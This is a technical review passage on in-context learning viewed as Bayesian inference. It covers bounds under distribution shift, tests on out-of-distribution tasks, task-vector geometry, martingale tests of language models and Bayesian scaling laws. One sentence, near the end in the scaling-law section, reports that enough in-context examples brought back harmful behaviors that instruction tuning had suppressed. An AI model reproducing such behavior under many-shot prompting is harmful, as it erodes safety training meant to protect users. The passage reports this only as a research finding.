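Wakayama and Suzuki prove a more reassuring result for their uniform-attention network. When the input distribution changes, the Bayes gap grows by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Shifting every input by 0.01 gives a distance of 0.01, and doubling standard normal inputs in 10 dimensions gives about 3.1.

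Covariate shift adds no penalty to the posterior variance, because the variance depends only on the new distribution. The shift can even make the problem easier. For example, with noisy outputs and long prompts, doubling each input cuts the Bayes predictor's error, relative to the variance of the outputs, by about three quarters.

A model can be stable under small shifts and still fail under large ones. If the covariance in the linear example rises only from 1 to 1.1, the layer's estimate in a long prompt moves from 0.78w to 0.86w, which happens to be an improvement.

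The bound stops being useful when the penalty exceeds the largest possible error. If the functions and the clipped outputs lie between −1 and 1, the Bayes gap cannot exceed 4. With 1,000 features and d = 2, Wakayama and Suzuki's limits on the weights allow a prediction to change by about 1,000 times the distance the examples move, ignoring constants. A bound that covers every network within those limits reaches 4 after a shift of roughly 0.001. The limits also grow with the number of features, so a network large enough to match the Bayes predictor closely in pretraining has a weaker guarantee under shift. A trained network may be far smoother than the limits require, but one would have to measure this.

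### Familiar hypotheses at new frequencies

A milder change keeps every hypothesis within the support and alters only how often each one occurs. Ma and colleagues measure this change by the chi-squared divergence between the test distribution μ and the pretraining prior π:

$$\chi^2(\mu,\pi)=\sum_h\frac{\mu(h)^2}{\pi(h)}-1$$

The χ² divergence of the test distribution from the pretraining distribution is zero when the two are the same. If one hypothesis generates 1% of pretraining prompts but all test prompts, χ² + 1 is 1/0.01 = 100.

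Their bound follows from a short argument. M is the model's prediction, B is the Bayes predictor's prediction, and f is the true value, all between −R and R. G is the Bayes gap on pretraining prompts.

1. Since M − f = (M − B) + (B − f), the squared error (M − f)² is at most 2(M − B)² + 2(B − f)².
2. Averaging (M − B)² over test prompts is the same as averaging it over pretraining prompts with weights μ/π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the result is at most √(χ² + 1) times the square root of the pretraining average of (M − B)⁴.
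3. M and B differ by at most 2R, so the average of (M − B)⁴ is at most 4R²G.

Together these steps give

$$\text{test error}\le 4R\sqrt{(\chi^2+1)\,G}+2\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[(B-f)^2\big]$$

To keep the first term below a fixed level, the Bayes gap G must shrink in proportion to 1/(χ² + 1). If χ² + 1 = 100, the gap must be 100 times smaller than it would need to be without a shift. In Ma and colleagues' learnability theorem, reducing the gap requires a larger network and more pretraining prompts. If the network is already large enough, only the number of prompts has to grow, by a factor of about 100, ignoring logarithmic factors.

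The second term is the Bayes predictor's error on the test hypotheses, which falls as the prompt includes more examples. Ma and colleagues bound it for every hypothesis in the support, so the rate at which it falls doesn't depend on the new frequencies. In their experiment, a transformer pretrained on functions of mixed smoothness had nearly the same error with and without a shift.

The bound can be very loose. In the 1% example with R = 1 and G = 0.0001, the first term is 0.4. But prompts from that hypothesis make up 1% of pretraining, so the gap on them can't exceed 100G, or 0.01, and the first term could be reduced to 0.02. The chi-squared version is useful mainly when the ratio μ/π has no upper limit.

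The bound also excludes single hypotheses drawn from a continuous prior. Suppose all coin biases between 0 and 1 are equally likely in pretraining. If test coins have biases spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.71, then χ² + 1 = 100, but if every test coin has a bias of exactly 0.7, the divergence is infinite. A small average gap still allows large errors on a particular coin, as with Yan and colleagues' confidence intervals. The divergence is also infinite when any test hypotheses lie outside the prior's support, so the bound gives no information about them.

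### Weight vectors outside the support

No theorem covers what deep transformers do in general with hypotheses outside the pretraining distribution, but in experiments the transformers sometimes succeed. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained 12 GPT-2-style networks on linear regression in 10 dimensions, with 50 examples per prompt. All weight vectors had length one, and those used in pretraining lay within an angle φ of a fixed direction, forming a cap on a sphere. The angle φ varied across the networks from 15° to 180°, where the cap becomes the whole sphere. The team tested each network on vectors at increasing angles from the cap's center.

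For φ below about 120°, the networks predicted well inside the cap and much worse outside it. Above that angle, they predicted about equally well everywhere, even for vectors nearly opposite the center of the cap. When the outputs had a noise variance of 0.25, the change came at about 135°.

The Bayes predictor for the same cap cannot settle on a weight vector outside it. For a weight vector 175° from the center, the closest vector in a 120° cap is 55° away. Predicting with that closest vector gives an expected squared error of 0.85, compared with 1 for answering zero to every query. The trained networks did better outside the cap because they did not match the Bayes predictor there. Raventós and colleagues found the same kind of departure from the Bayes predictor when pretraining used many separate tasks.

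Specialisation also helped on short prompts. Networks trained on narrow caps beat least squares inside their own cap because the range of possible weight vectors supplied information that the examples had not yet provided.

The 120° threshold did not depend on the number of layers (two, three or ten) or on the dimension. A 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere in 3 dimensions but 94% in 10, so the share of hypotheses covered doesn't explain the threshold. Other tasks had different thresholds, about 135° for a classification task and either 60° or 135° for small non-linear functions, depending on how the team drew the functions' weights. The cap also had to contain enough distinct training tasks, because networks trained on only a few failed even on new vectors inside it.

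### Missing directions

In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained GPT-2-style networks in 20 dimensions but restricted the inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace. The networks predicted well on new prompts with inputs from this subspace, but their error was large on inputs from the remaining 10 dimensions, where least squares still solved the problem. When they blended the two kinds of input, the error rose gradually with the share of the component outside the training subspace.

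A simple explanation is that, under plain gradient descent, the first-layer weights that act on the missing directions receive no gradient, so they keep their random starting values. In Zhang and colleagues' linear layer, gradient flow likewise leaves the corresponding entries of the matrix U unchanged.

Hill and colleagues found very similar results when they restricted the weight vectors to a subspace and allowed all inputs. But a perfect Bayesian would fail that test too, because the pretraining prior excludes every weight vector outside the subspace. Restricting the inputs instead is the stronger test of whether a network has learned least squares, because the prior still includes the weight vectors being tested.

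Hill and colleagues also cite results on familiar prompts, where least squares, once it had enough examples, had an error several orders of magnitude lower than the networks'. This is weaker evidence because least squares is exact up to rounding when there is no noise, so even a very good approximation has an error many times larger. A network trained with noisy outputs also behaved much like ridge regression on noise-free prompts, as the Bayes predictor for noisy data would.

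The table sorts the regression experiments and the linear-layer result by what changed between pretraining and test.

| Change at test time | Pretraining data | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of the inputs | One covariance, linear layer | Zhang and colleagues | Slope wrong by the square of the scale |
| Scale of the inputs | One or many covariances, GPT-2 | Zhang and colleagues | Good only for moderate changes |
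| Direction of the inputs | 10 of 20 dimensions | Hill and colleagues | Failure |
| Direction of the weights | 10 of 20 dimensions | Hill and colleagues | Failure |
| Direction of the weights | Cap below about 120° | Goddard and colleagues | Failure outside the cap |
| Direction of the weights | Cap above about 120° | Goddard and colleagues | Success everywhere |

The last three rows are consistent once we distinguish between kinds of new weight vectors. Goddard and colleagues attribute the difference in results to how similar the test vectors are to the pretraining vectors. In their account, Hill and colleagues' test vectors are at right angles to every pretraining vector, so pretraining provides no information about them. A cap, by contrast, includes vectors with some component in every direction. Covering every direction isn't sufficient, though, because a 15° cap also does this, and the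 network trained on it failed on vectors outside it. A deep network can also exploit a narrow range of pretraining weight vectors, and it then does worse on vectors beyond that range.

A single linear layer can specialise less, because it depends on the pretraining weight vectors only through the average of ββᵀ. This helps explain why it works for any weight vector when the prompt is long but fails on rescaled inputs, which moderately large GPT-2 networks can handle. Robustness to one kind of shift is therefore poor evidence of robustness to another. For example, Goddard and colleagues note that transformers in earlier experiments mostly failed on new types of function even after varied pretraining.

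### Unfamiliar instructions and composed tasks

Language-model prompts usually contain an instruction as well as examples, and the instruction can be outside the support of the pretraining distribution even when the task is not. Tong and colleagues describe a speaker of Indian English who uses "revert" to mean "reply", when the word may appear in the model's pretraining data mainly in code, where it means "undo". If the pretraining distribution never pairs an instruction with the intended task, that task has zero posterior probability under Bayes' rule, whatever examples the prompt contains.

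Tong and colleagues avoid the zero by assumption. They represent instructions as vectors, draw a line from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one, and assume that the log-likelihood ratios between tasks can be continued along this line and stay finite. The unfamiliar instruction then counts as a fixed amount of evidence against the right task. If that amount is 10 nats and each example provides 0.5 nats for the right task, 20 examples offset it, and the error then falls exponentially as before.

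Repeating the same instruction before every example adds no further penalty, because all the copies come from a single choice, but using a different unfamiliar instruction before each example adds a new penalty each time. If each penalty in this case were 0.6 nats, the prompt would favor the wrong task more strongly as it grew.

The theorem also assumes that the examples can distinguish the tasks and that the real network stays close to the extended Bayes predictor. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining distribution doesn't determine the extended values. The theorem has to assume both how the predictor is extended and that the network stays close to it, because the pretraining loss doesn't determine either.

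To test the contrast, Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B, a large language model, three-digit addition problems with the plus sign replaced by another symbol. When every example used ×, the probabilities of the correct digits became steadier as examples were added. When the symbol varied among ×, / and −, the probabilities kept fluctuating in prompts of up to 50 examples. These results fit the theory, but the experiment used a single fixed query, and all three symbols are common in pretraining data.

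For a task that is itself outside the support, the same paper proposes a plan made of supported subtasks. If the plan has K steps and the prompt shows the intermediate results for N examples, the final error is at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big(\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N}+\varepsilon_k\Big)$$

Each term applies Tong and colleagues' bound for a single supported task to one step, where ε_k is the network's error on that step. With ten steps and an ε_k of 0.01 each, the bound stays above 0.1 however many examples the prompt contains. The result assumes that someone supplies the plan and that the network receives a separate prompt for each step, so the network never has to infer the new task as a whole. It also requires the examples to identify each subtask at every intermediate result that the correct execution can reach.

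The quality of the plan mattered in practice. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, on six-digit addition and then asked it to add seven-digit numbers. A plan built from operations it had been trained on gave more stable steps than a plan that required seven-digit additions along the way. The plan with seven-digit additions did worse than answering directly.

### Several hypotheses in one prompt

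Xie and colleagues' prompts spliced together examples from a single hypothesis. A long conversation may instead move from one task to another, with earlier examples still in view. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analyze a linear attention layer on a sequence of regression tasks with M examples each. A mask prevents each position from using later ones, but the layer still averages over all the tasks so far. With standard normal inputs and long training prompts, its expected squared error on task t approaches

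$$\Big\|\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}w_s-w_t\Big\|^2$$

as M grows. If the weight vectors are independent and standard normal in d dimensions, this averages d(1 − 1/t). In 10 dimensions the error is 5 on the second task and 9 on the tenth, compared with 10 for answering zero. Longer prompts reduce only the sampling error, which is about 1.3 on the second task with 40 examples per task. If the tasks are identical, the lasting error disappears and the earlier examples are useful.

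The interference that Li and colleagues attribute to attention also occurs with least squares, which approaches the same average of weight vectors when fitted to the pooled examples. It affects any method that assumes one hypothesis generated the whole prompt. A Bayes predictor would ignore the earlier tasks if its pretraining prior included task switches with their positions marked.

They also define forgetting as the change in the answer to a task-t query between the end of task t and the end of the prompt. They conclude that later tasks cause more forgetting when they resemble task t, but their formula implies the opposite for long prompts. With two identical tasks, the average weight vector stays the same and the answer hardly changes. If the second task's weight vector is the negative of the first's, the estimate for the first task drops from w₁ to zero.

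In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the prompt contained film reviews labelled by sentiment, followed by news items labelled by topic. With one example per task, the reviews lowered accuracy on the news from 73.6% to 58.0%, but with 19 they no longer lowered it. Accuracy fell further when the prompt returned to reviews after the news, from 93.4% to 47.2% with one example per task and from 92.2% to 53.6% with 19. Both results are close to guessing, since there are only two sentiments. The recovery on the news shows that a softmax transformer can discount earlier examples, which the linear layer cannot do. Some errors on the reviews may be news topics rather than wrong sentiments, but accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two.

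*When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) studied how well small transformers recover when the function generating the examples switches partway through a prompt. Each test prompt contained up to 20 examples of a linear function of two inputs, followed by up to 20 of a quadratic one, or the reverse. No training prompt contained a switch. More linear examples made the later quadratic predictions worse, and additional quadratic examples reduced the error by less and less.

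Some persistence is reasonable given this pretraining. Each training prompt came from a single function, so three noise-free linear examples rule out every quadratic function with two weights. After the switch, no function in the pretraining support fits the whole prompt, so the loss does not define a right answer. If pretraining had included switches, two quadratic examples after a known switch would have been enough to determine the new function.

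The speed of recovery also depended on the order of training. Networks that trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest, and networks that saw both kinds in random order throughout recovered slowest. Rød and colleagues treat quick recovery as resilience, but the fastest networks had spent the second half of training on quadratic functions alone, and may have recovered quickly because they had partly forgotten the linear ones.

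## Tests of the Bayesian account on trained models

In synthetic experiments, researchers can often calculate the Bayes predictor and compare a trained network with it. A language model's prior is unknown, so researchers have to test for properties that all Bayesian predictors of a given kind share.

### Comparing predictions with the exact answer

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) studies 12-layer transformers trained on prompts from mixtures of function classes. For one mixture, the Bayes predictor is easy to compute exactly. The examples are noise-free and come from a weight vector with ten entries, where the first is 3 or −3 with equal probability and the other nine are standard normal. The Bayes predictor finds the best prediction for each sign and averages the two, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the signs.

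Suppose the first example has 1 as its first input and 3 as its output, and the squares of its other inputs add up to 9. This example provides 2 nats of evidence for the positive sign, whose posterior probability is then 0.88. The Bayes predictor therefore estimates the first entry as 2.28, whereas a method that picked the likelier sign would use 3. Panwar and colleagues collected the transformer's answers to 20 queries and solved for the weight vector behind them. This vector was almost identical to the Bayes predictor's at every prompt length.

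Contrary to what Bai and colleagues' account of algorithm selection suggests, Panwar and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't first recognise the task and then solve it. Only the shortest prompts support this conclusion. The first example supplies about 2.6 nats of evidence on average and later ones supply more, so after two or three examples, picking one sign gives nearly the same answer as averaging over both.

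A harder test uses a prior under which the Bayes predictor makes sizeable errors, because a network that merely predicts well would not reproduce them. *Universal priors* (2026) ran this test with priors on 2, 5 or 10 possibilities, and the trained transformer very closely matched the Bayes predictor, including its errors. On prompts whose lengths differed from those in training, its predictions instead resembled those of a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power α before applying Bayes' rule. With α = 0.5, the odds for coin A after 8 heads in 10 flips would fall from 6.87 to 2.62.

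Averages over many prompts can also hide errors that cancel out. Agarwal and colleagues therefore checked individual sequences, using a transformer with 2.67 million parameters and one-to-one mappings between symbols. The exact uncertainty about the next output drops whenever a new pair rules out an output, and falls to zero when an input repeats. The network's uncertainty followed these drops with an average error of 0.003 bits over 2,000 new mappings.

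### Predictions made in advance

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, used sequences in which evidence about one symbol also helps predict what follows another. They ran the transformer and the Bayes predictor on the same test sequences and measured how many more bits of log loss each had than a predictor given the source.

In one source, each of 16 labels stands for a pair of values, the first drawn from two options and the second from eight. The two values follow independent Markov chains, and the assignment of labels to pairs changes with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayes predictor loses 0.038 bits per token, and a Bayesian method that ignores the pairs loses 0.124. Two-layer transformers lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, so they gained nothing from the hidden structure. Eight-layer transformers with more training lost 0.040 bits in both runs. Because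 depth and training changed together, we can't tell which mattered more.

Feder and Urbanke then worked out from the prior alone how the Bayes predictor would behave in situations that the training loss hardly covers.

| Test | Quantity | Bayes predictor | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly permuted labels | Loss per token after 1,024 tokens | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Both chains replaced partway through | Extra loss per token after 1,024 tokens | 0.345 | 0.350 |
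| Same tokens, with and without their order | Benefit of order per token after 64 tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |
| Coins, with a two-value or a uniform prior | Bits saved by the two-value prior over 256 flips | 2.290 | 2.293 |

The test with permuted labels is the most informative of these. The networks had trained on 64 labels, each assigned to a fixed pair, and permuting the labels destroys the independence of the two halves. The Bayes predictor can only fit two independent chains, so it keeps losing more than 2 bits per token however long the sequence is. The transformer lost almost the same amount. The test with replaced chains is weaker evidence. The figure of 0.345 is twice the extra loss from replacing one chain, but any predictor that treats the halves separately and in the same way would show the same doubling.

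Feder and Urbanke caution that equal losses don't show that the network computes a posterior. The average of two coins' forecasts is a single number, and a network could produce that number without representing either coin.

### Task vectors and the posterior

Evidence about the computation has to come from inside the network. Gibson and colleagues had already read the posterior out of a memorising circuit. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) defines more generally what a representation of the posterior should look like. Yan, Yang and Zhong, who are not the team that studied confidence intervals, trained small transformers on rolls of a biased die, linear regression, and Markov chains with six states. The basic experiments used only three hypotheses for each kind of data.

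At every position, each layer produces a hidden state, here a list of 128 numbers. The task vector θ_k of hypothesis k is the average hidden state late in sequences from that hypothesis, minus the average over all hypotheses. Yan and colleagues then test four properties:

1. Late in a sequence, the hidden state depends only on the hypothesis and the current token.
2. The two contribute separately, so the hidden state is the overall average plus a task vector plus a vector for the token.
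3. Earlier in the sequence, a weighted average of the task vectors takes the place of the single one.
4. The weights in this average are the posterior probabilities.

Together they give

$$h_t\approx\mu_t+\sum_k\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k+\nu_{s_t}$$

where μ_t is the overall average, β_{t,k} is the weight of hypothesis k and ν is the vector for the current token s_t. For two coins with posterior probabilities of 0.87 and 0.13, the task component would lie 13% of the way from coin A's vector to coin B's. Three task vectors form a triangle, and the hidden state should move from its centre towards one corner as evidence accumulates.

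The trained networks largely behaved this way. At the end of the sequences, the hypothesis and the current token accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the hidden states, and the fitted weights closely followed the exact posterior. The properties held best in the middle layers. In the last layer of the Markov network, the weighted average explained only 52% of the variation. We would expect this if the late layers turn the posterior into a forecast, because the next state depends jointly on the chain and the current state.

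The dice provide weaker evidence than the Markov chains. For dice, the Bayes forecast is a weighted average of three fixed distributions, so a network that stored only its forecast could produce the same triangle.

Yan and colleagues tested whether the triangle affects the output by moving the hidden states to random points inside it. In the Markov network, the divergence between the output and the forecast for the chosen weights fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they assigned the corners to the wrong hypotheses, the divergence stayed between 0.14 and 0.20. The network therefore uses the individual task vectors, not just the plane that contains them.

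Their first theorem shows that this representation is sufficient. If a layer has the four properties and some further structural conditions hold, two more transformer blocks can look up each hypothesis's forecast for the current token and average them using the posterior weights. Like the earlier constructions, the theorem doesn't cover training.

### New hypotheses and a second subspace

A die that never appeared in pretraining may not be a weighted average of the three stored dice. The second theorem of Yan and colleagues concerns networks that nevertheless predict such new hypotheses accurately. It shows that some of their hidden states must lie outside the space of the task vectors, at a distance of at least

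$$\frac{c-\delta}{L}-\frac{C}{2^{d_0/k}-1}$$

Here k is the dimension of the task-vector space, and d₀ is the number of independent ways the correct forecast can vary. The forecast error is at most δ, L limits how fast the forecast can change with the hidden state, and c and C are positive constants. Three task vectors give k = 2, and a six-sided die has d₀ = 5, so the last term is 0.21C. With d₀ = 20, it would be 0.001C.

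Intuitively, a smooth decoder can distinguish clearly different dice only if their hidden states are well separated. A bounded part of a plane can hold far fewer well-separated points than a five-dimensional region, so it doesn't have room for all these states. The theorem's constants are unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate a number for the experiments.

In those experiments, three common hypotheses generated 90% of the pretraining sequences and a varying number of rare ones generated the rest. With enough rare hypotheses, the networks also predicted well on new hypotheses, where their hidden states were nearly at right angles to the common task vectors. The theorem doesn't predict right angles, and a low overlap is weak evidence by itself because a random direction in 128 dimensions has only about 1.6% of its squared length in any given plane.

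Yan and colleagues got stronger evidence by removing parts of the hidden states. They removed either the task-vector space or a second subspace orthogonal to it, which they had found by optimisation on separate data from the rare hypotheses. The table shows the percentage of the examples' benefit that the network lost.

| Network | Removed | Loss on common hypotheses | Loss on new hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
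| Dice | Task-vector space | 211 | 12 |
| Dice | Second subspace | 4 | 96 |
| Markov chains | Task-vector space | 132 | 13 |
| Markov chains | Second subspace | 2 | 100 |
| Regression | Task-vector space | 84 | −1 |
| Regression | Second subspace | 3 | 85 |

Values above 100% mean the network predicted worse than without the examples. Removing random directions gave values of at most 3%. One network can therefore retrieve stored hypotheses and fit new ones with largely separate parts of its hidden state. How it fits new hypotheses remains unexplained.

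### Where task vectors break down

In the dice, regression and Markov data, once we know the hypothesis, only the current token or input matters for the next prediction. Yan and colleagues also tried data without this property, called the planted Dyck language. Each hypothesis was one of 16,796 balanced strings of 20 brackets; (()()) is a shorter example. They planted its brackets one by one at random places in a stream of random digits. A closing bracket can match an opening one arbitrarily far back, so no fixed number of recent tokens summarises what came before.

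The network reached a near-optimal loss, but even the first of the four properties failed. At positions that required long-range matching, a summary of the last three brackets left nearly all the variation in the hidden states unexplained, and the number of brackets still open left 58 to 84% unexplained. The full list of brackets so far left only about 3% unexplained, so the network had stored the whole list. A task vector made by averaging hidden states would be misleading here, because the hidden states never settle around one point per hypothesis.

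This failure concerns the simple geometry of task vectors and doesn't count against Bayesian inference. If all the strings are equally likely, predicting the next bracket requires only the number still open and the position in the string. But the posterior over the strings depends on the full list, which the network kept. The geometry still held for Markov chains whose next state depends on up to ten previous states, once Yan and colleagues took all ten into account.

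### Forcing a network to infer the hypothesis

If transformers generalise poorly because they use shortcuts instead of inferring the hypothesis, forcing them to infer it should help. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a modified transformer. One part of the network compresses the examples into a short vector. A separate part makes the prediction from this vector and the query, without access to the examples. In an ordinary transformer of the same size, the query can attend to the examples directly.

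The compressed vector usually contained the hypothesis. A linear readout recovered the true weights in linear regression, for instance, and editing the vector changed the predictions in the right way. Yet the modified network did no better than the ordinary transformer, which was slightly ahead on familiar prompts. On regression queries with three times the usual standard deviation, both did much worse, though the ordinary transformer's performance fell slightly less. On classification and on reasoning puzzles with new combinations of familiar rules, both generalised about equally well.

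Mittal and colleagues traced the problem to the learned prediction function. Training the short vector directly to match the true hypothesis hardly helped. The network did much better on the distant queries when they replaced the prediction function with the correct one, which for linear regression is an inner product. An exception was regression on small neural networks, where the hypothesis was probably too hard to infer from the examples.

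The network must therefore learn both to infer the right hypothesis and to compute the output from that hypothesis and the query. Pretraining tests this computation only on the kinds of queries in its training data. A network that has learned to multiply small numbers can be wrong about large ones even when it has inferred the hypothesis's weights exactly.

Mittal and colleagues also looked for a part of the ordinary transformer that they could edit to change the inferred hypothesis, but found none. Yan and colleagues succeeded with ordinary transformers, but they had only three hypotheses and knew where in the hidden state to look.

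### A test that needs no prior

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found a way to test language models without knowing their prior. They assume exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the observations has no effect on their joint probability. By a theorem of de Finetti, a predictor for an endless exchangeable sequence is always equivalent to Bayesian inference about a hidden hypothesis that generates the observations independently. Every such predictor has the martingale property: given the data so far, it assigns the same distribution to the next observation as to any later one,

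$$p(z_{n+1}\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(z_{n+k}\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)$$

For the coin with a uniform prior, the forecast probability of heads after 8 heads in 10 flips is 0.75. One more head would raise it to 0.769, and one more tail would lower it to 0.692. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the current probabilities of heads and tails, is 0.75 × 0.769 + 0.25 × 0.692 = 0.75. Flips that the model generates itself contain no new information, so they shouldn't change the forecast on average. If the two updated forecasts were 0.80 and 0.70, their weighted average would be 0.775, so the forecast would rise on average without any new data.

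To apply the test, Falck and colleagues gave a model some observations, let it generate many continuations, and checked whether the averages stayed constant and how successive generated values varied together. They compared the results with the range a reference Bayesian model produces. They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

- **Coin flips.** After 50 observed flips, most models passed on continuations of 25 flips, while GPT-4 failed for two of the three biases. Failures became more common on continuations of 100 flips.
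- **Normally distributed numbers.** After 100 observations, every model in this experiment except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.
- **Symptoms and diseases in words.** GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the reference.

The spread of the continuations also showed the models' uncertainty about the coin's bias. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, this uncertainty shrank more slowly with more data than it would under Bayes' rule. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few flips. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the reference.

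Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They acknowledge that small errors accumulate along a continuation. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behavior at each step, it does so at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations. Failures on short continuations are therefore more serious.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. On average, the answer probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Most of the drift disappeared when the sequence started with five answers that the model had given separately, and fine-tuning also reduced it. The martingale property requires a stable average, but a stable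 average doesn't guarantee the property, because a model that just imitated the mix of its earlier answers would also level off.

### Recovering a network's prior and posterior

Besides testing for coherence, researchers can use generated continuations to recover the prior and posterior that a network has learned, as Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) do in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* They call a transformer Bayes-filtered if it is trained on sequences whose hypotheses come from a prior, as in most of the synthetic experiments.

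If a network treats coin flips, written as ones and zeros, as exchangeable, the share of ones in a very long continuation is a random draw from its distribution over biases. The draw comes from the prior if the prompt is empty and from the posterior otherwise. A transformer trained with a uniform prior passed tests of both. After 5 ones and 27 zeros, for example, its draws closely matched the exact posterior. For regression, each draw is instead a least-squares fit to a long continuation.

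Comparing single predictions can miss differences that this method detects. Suppose the only example has the input (1, 1) and the output 1. Under a normal prior, the posterior for the two weights centres on (0.5, 0.5). Under a prior that favours one weight being near zero, the posterior has two peaks, near (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the same average. For the query (1, −1), both posteriors give an average prediction of zero, but under the second, the output is likely to be near 1 or −1.

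Aswadi and colleagues again found that models shift from memorising to generalising as the number of pretraining tasks increases, and that early generalisation later fades. With draws of coloured balls from urns, the shift was visible in the recovered posterior but not in the predictions at the same prompt length. In regression with eight pretraining tasks, however, the recovered posterior on unfamiliar prompts matched neither the memorising posterior nor the generalising one.

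That mismatch may mean that the network follows some other posterior, or that the method doesn't apply. The method requires the network's sequences to become approximately exchangeable in the long run, and nobody has a practical way to verify this for a trained network. The method is therefore least reliable for models that fail the martingale test, and Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether it works on language models.

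### Fitting Bayes' rule to language models

Another approach is to fit Bayes' rule to the way accuracy rises with the number of examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat a prompt as n equally informative examples from one of several hypotheses. The expected probability of the next example is then

$$\frac{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{Kn+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{Kn}}$$

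where ρ_m is the prior probability of hypothesis m and P_m is the probability it gives to one example. The fitted constant K allows an example to count for more or less than one full Bayesian update.

Suppose a behavior has a prior probability of 0.01, and each example of it has a probability of 0.8 under the matching hypothesis and 0.4 under the alternative. With K = 1, the predicted probability of the next example rises from 0.404 with no examples in the prompt to 0.765 after ten. If further training cut the prior to 0.001, a little over three more examples would make up for the reduction.

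Arora and colleagues fitted the Bayesian law and three formulas with no Bayesian basis to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average relative errors were 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.160, 0.164 and 0.168 for the others, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The similar errors are unsurprising because, with two hypotheses, the Bayesian law is an S-shaped curve in n, and the best of the other formulas is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of n. On small transformers trained on GINC, the Bayesian law was best at predicting the rest of the curve from its first 5%, but GINC's data themselves come from a mixture of hypotheses.

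Arora and colleagues therefore claim only that language models are compatible with the Bayesian account. They also use the law to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the fitted prior of harmful behaviors, but enough examples in the prompt still brought the behaviors back. The explanation that tuning changed mainly the prior depends on the law, although the finding that the behaviors came back does not.

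The hidden states of language models provide similarly suggestive evidence. Yan and colleagues examined 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on word tasks such as translating into French or giving the opposite. In the middle layers, hidden states moved towards the correct task vector as examples accumulated. On unnatural variants of the tasks, they stayed nearly at right angles to the task vectors. Gemma-3-4B was an exception to the general pattern.

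In a separate experiment, Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas. The weight on the correct persona's vector rose from 1/3 to 0.95. Bayesian updating would produce this rise, but so would many other ways of accumulating evidence, and there is no exact posterior to compare the weights with. They didn't intervene on the pretrained models, so this evidence is weaker than their evidence from small networks.

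### Refuted or only approximate

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail the martingale test and are not exact Bayesian predictors. They argue that these failures should be judged by how much they increase log loss. As in Müller and colleagues' result, the expected extra loss on data from the Bayesian reference model is the total Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Bayes forecasts, so sensitivity to the order of the examples raises the expected loss only by the amount it adds to this total.

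After 256 coin flips, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per flip for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter version, with a small correction that keeps the models' probabilities away from zero. By then, not knowing the bias adds only about 0.003 bits per flip to the Bayes predictor's loss. The smaller Qwen model therefore predicts about as well after 256 flips as exact inference does after roughly 30. Chlon and colleagues' bound also allows typical differences of up to 0.17 between the forecasts for two orderings of the same flips.

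They also compared the models with a simpler method that uses the observed share of each symbol as its forecast. The models were closer to the Bayes predictor, especially on short prompts, where the simpler method gives unseen symbols a probability of zero. This rules out a weak alternative, but correcting the zeros by adding one to each count gives the Bayes predictor for a uniform prior.

A wrong prior could also explain some failures. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* attributes most of the deviations it found to poorly calibrated priors and finds that the models' updates were broadly correct. The results in *BayesBench* are harder to explain this way. Over 100 flips, the larger models' forecasts often moved towards 0 or 1 even when the coin's bias was 0.25 or 0.75, whereas the influence of any reasonable prior would fade as the flips accumulated. However, the prompt asked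 the models to predict the next flip, so some may have put most of their probability on the more likely side instead of reporting the chance of heads.

A Bayesian predictor satisfies the martingale property only if all its hypotheses treat the data as exchangeable, so the martingale test assumes a particular kind of prior. In ordinary text, a row of zeros and ones may well follow a pattern or change partway through. A model that gives these possibilities some prior probability should make predictions that depend on the order of the data, and may fail the test even though it follows Bayes' rule.

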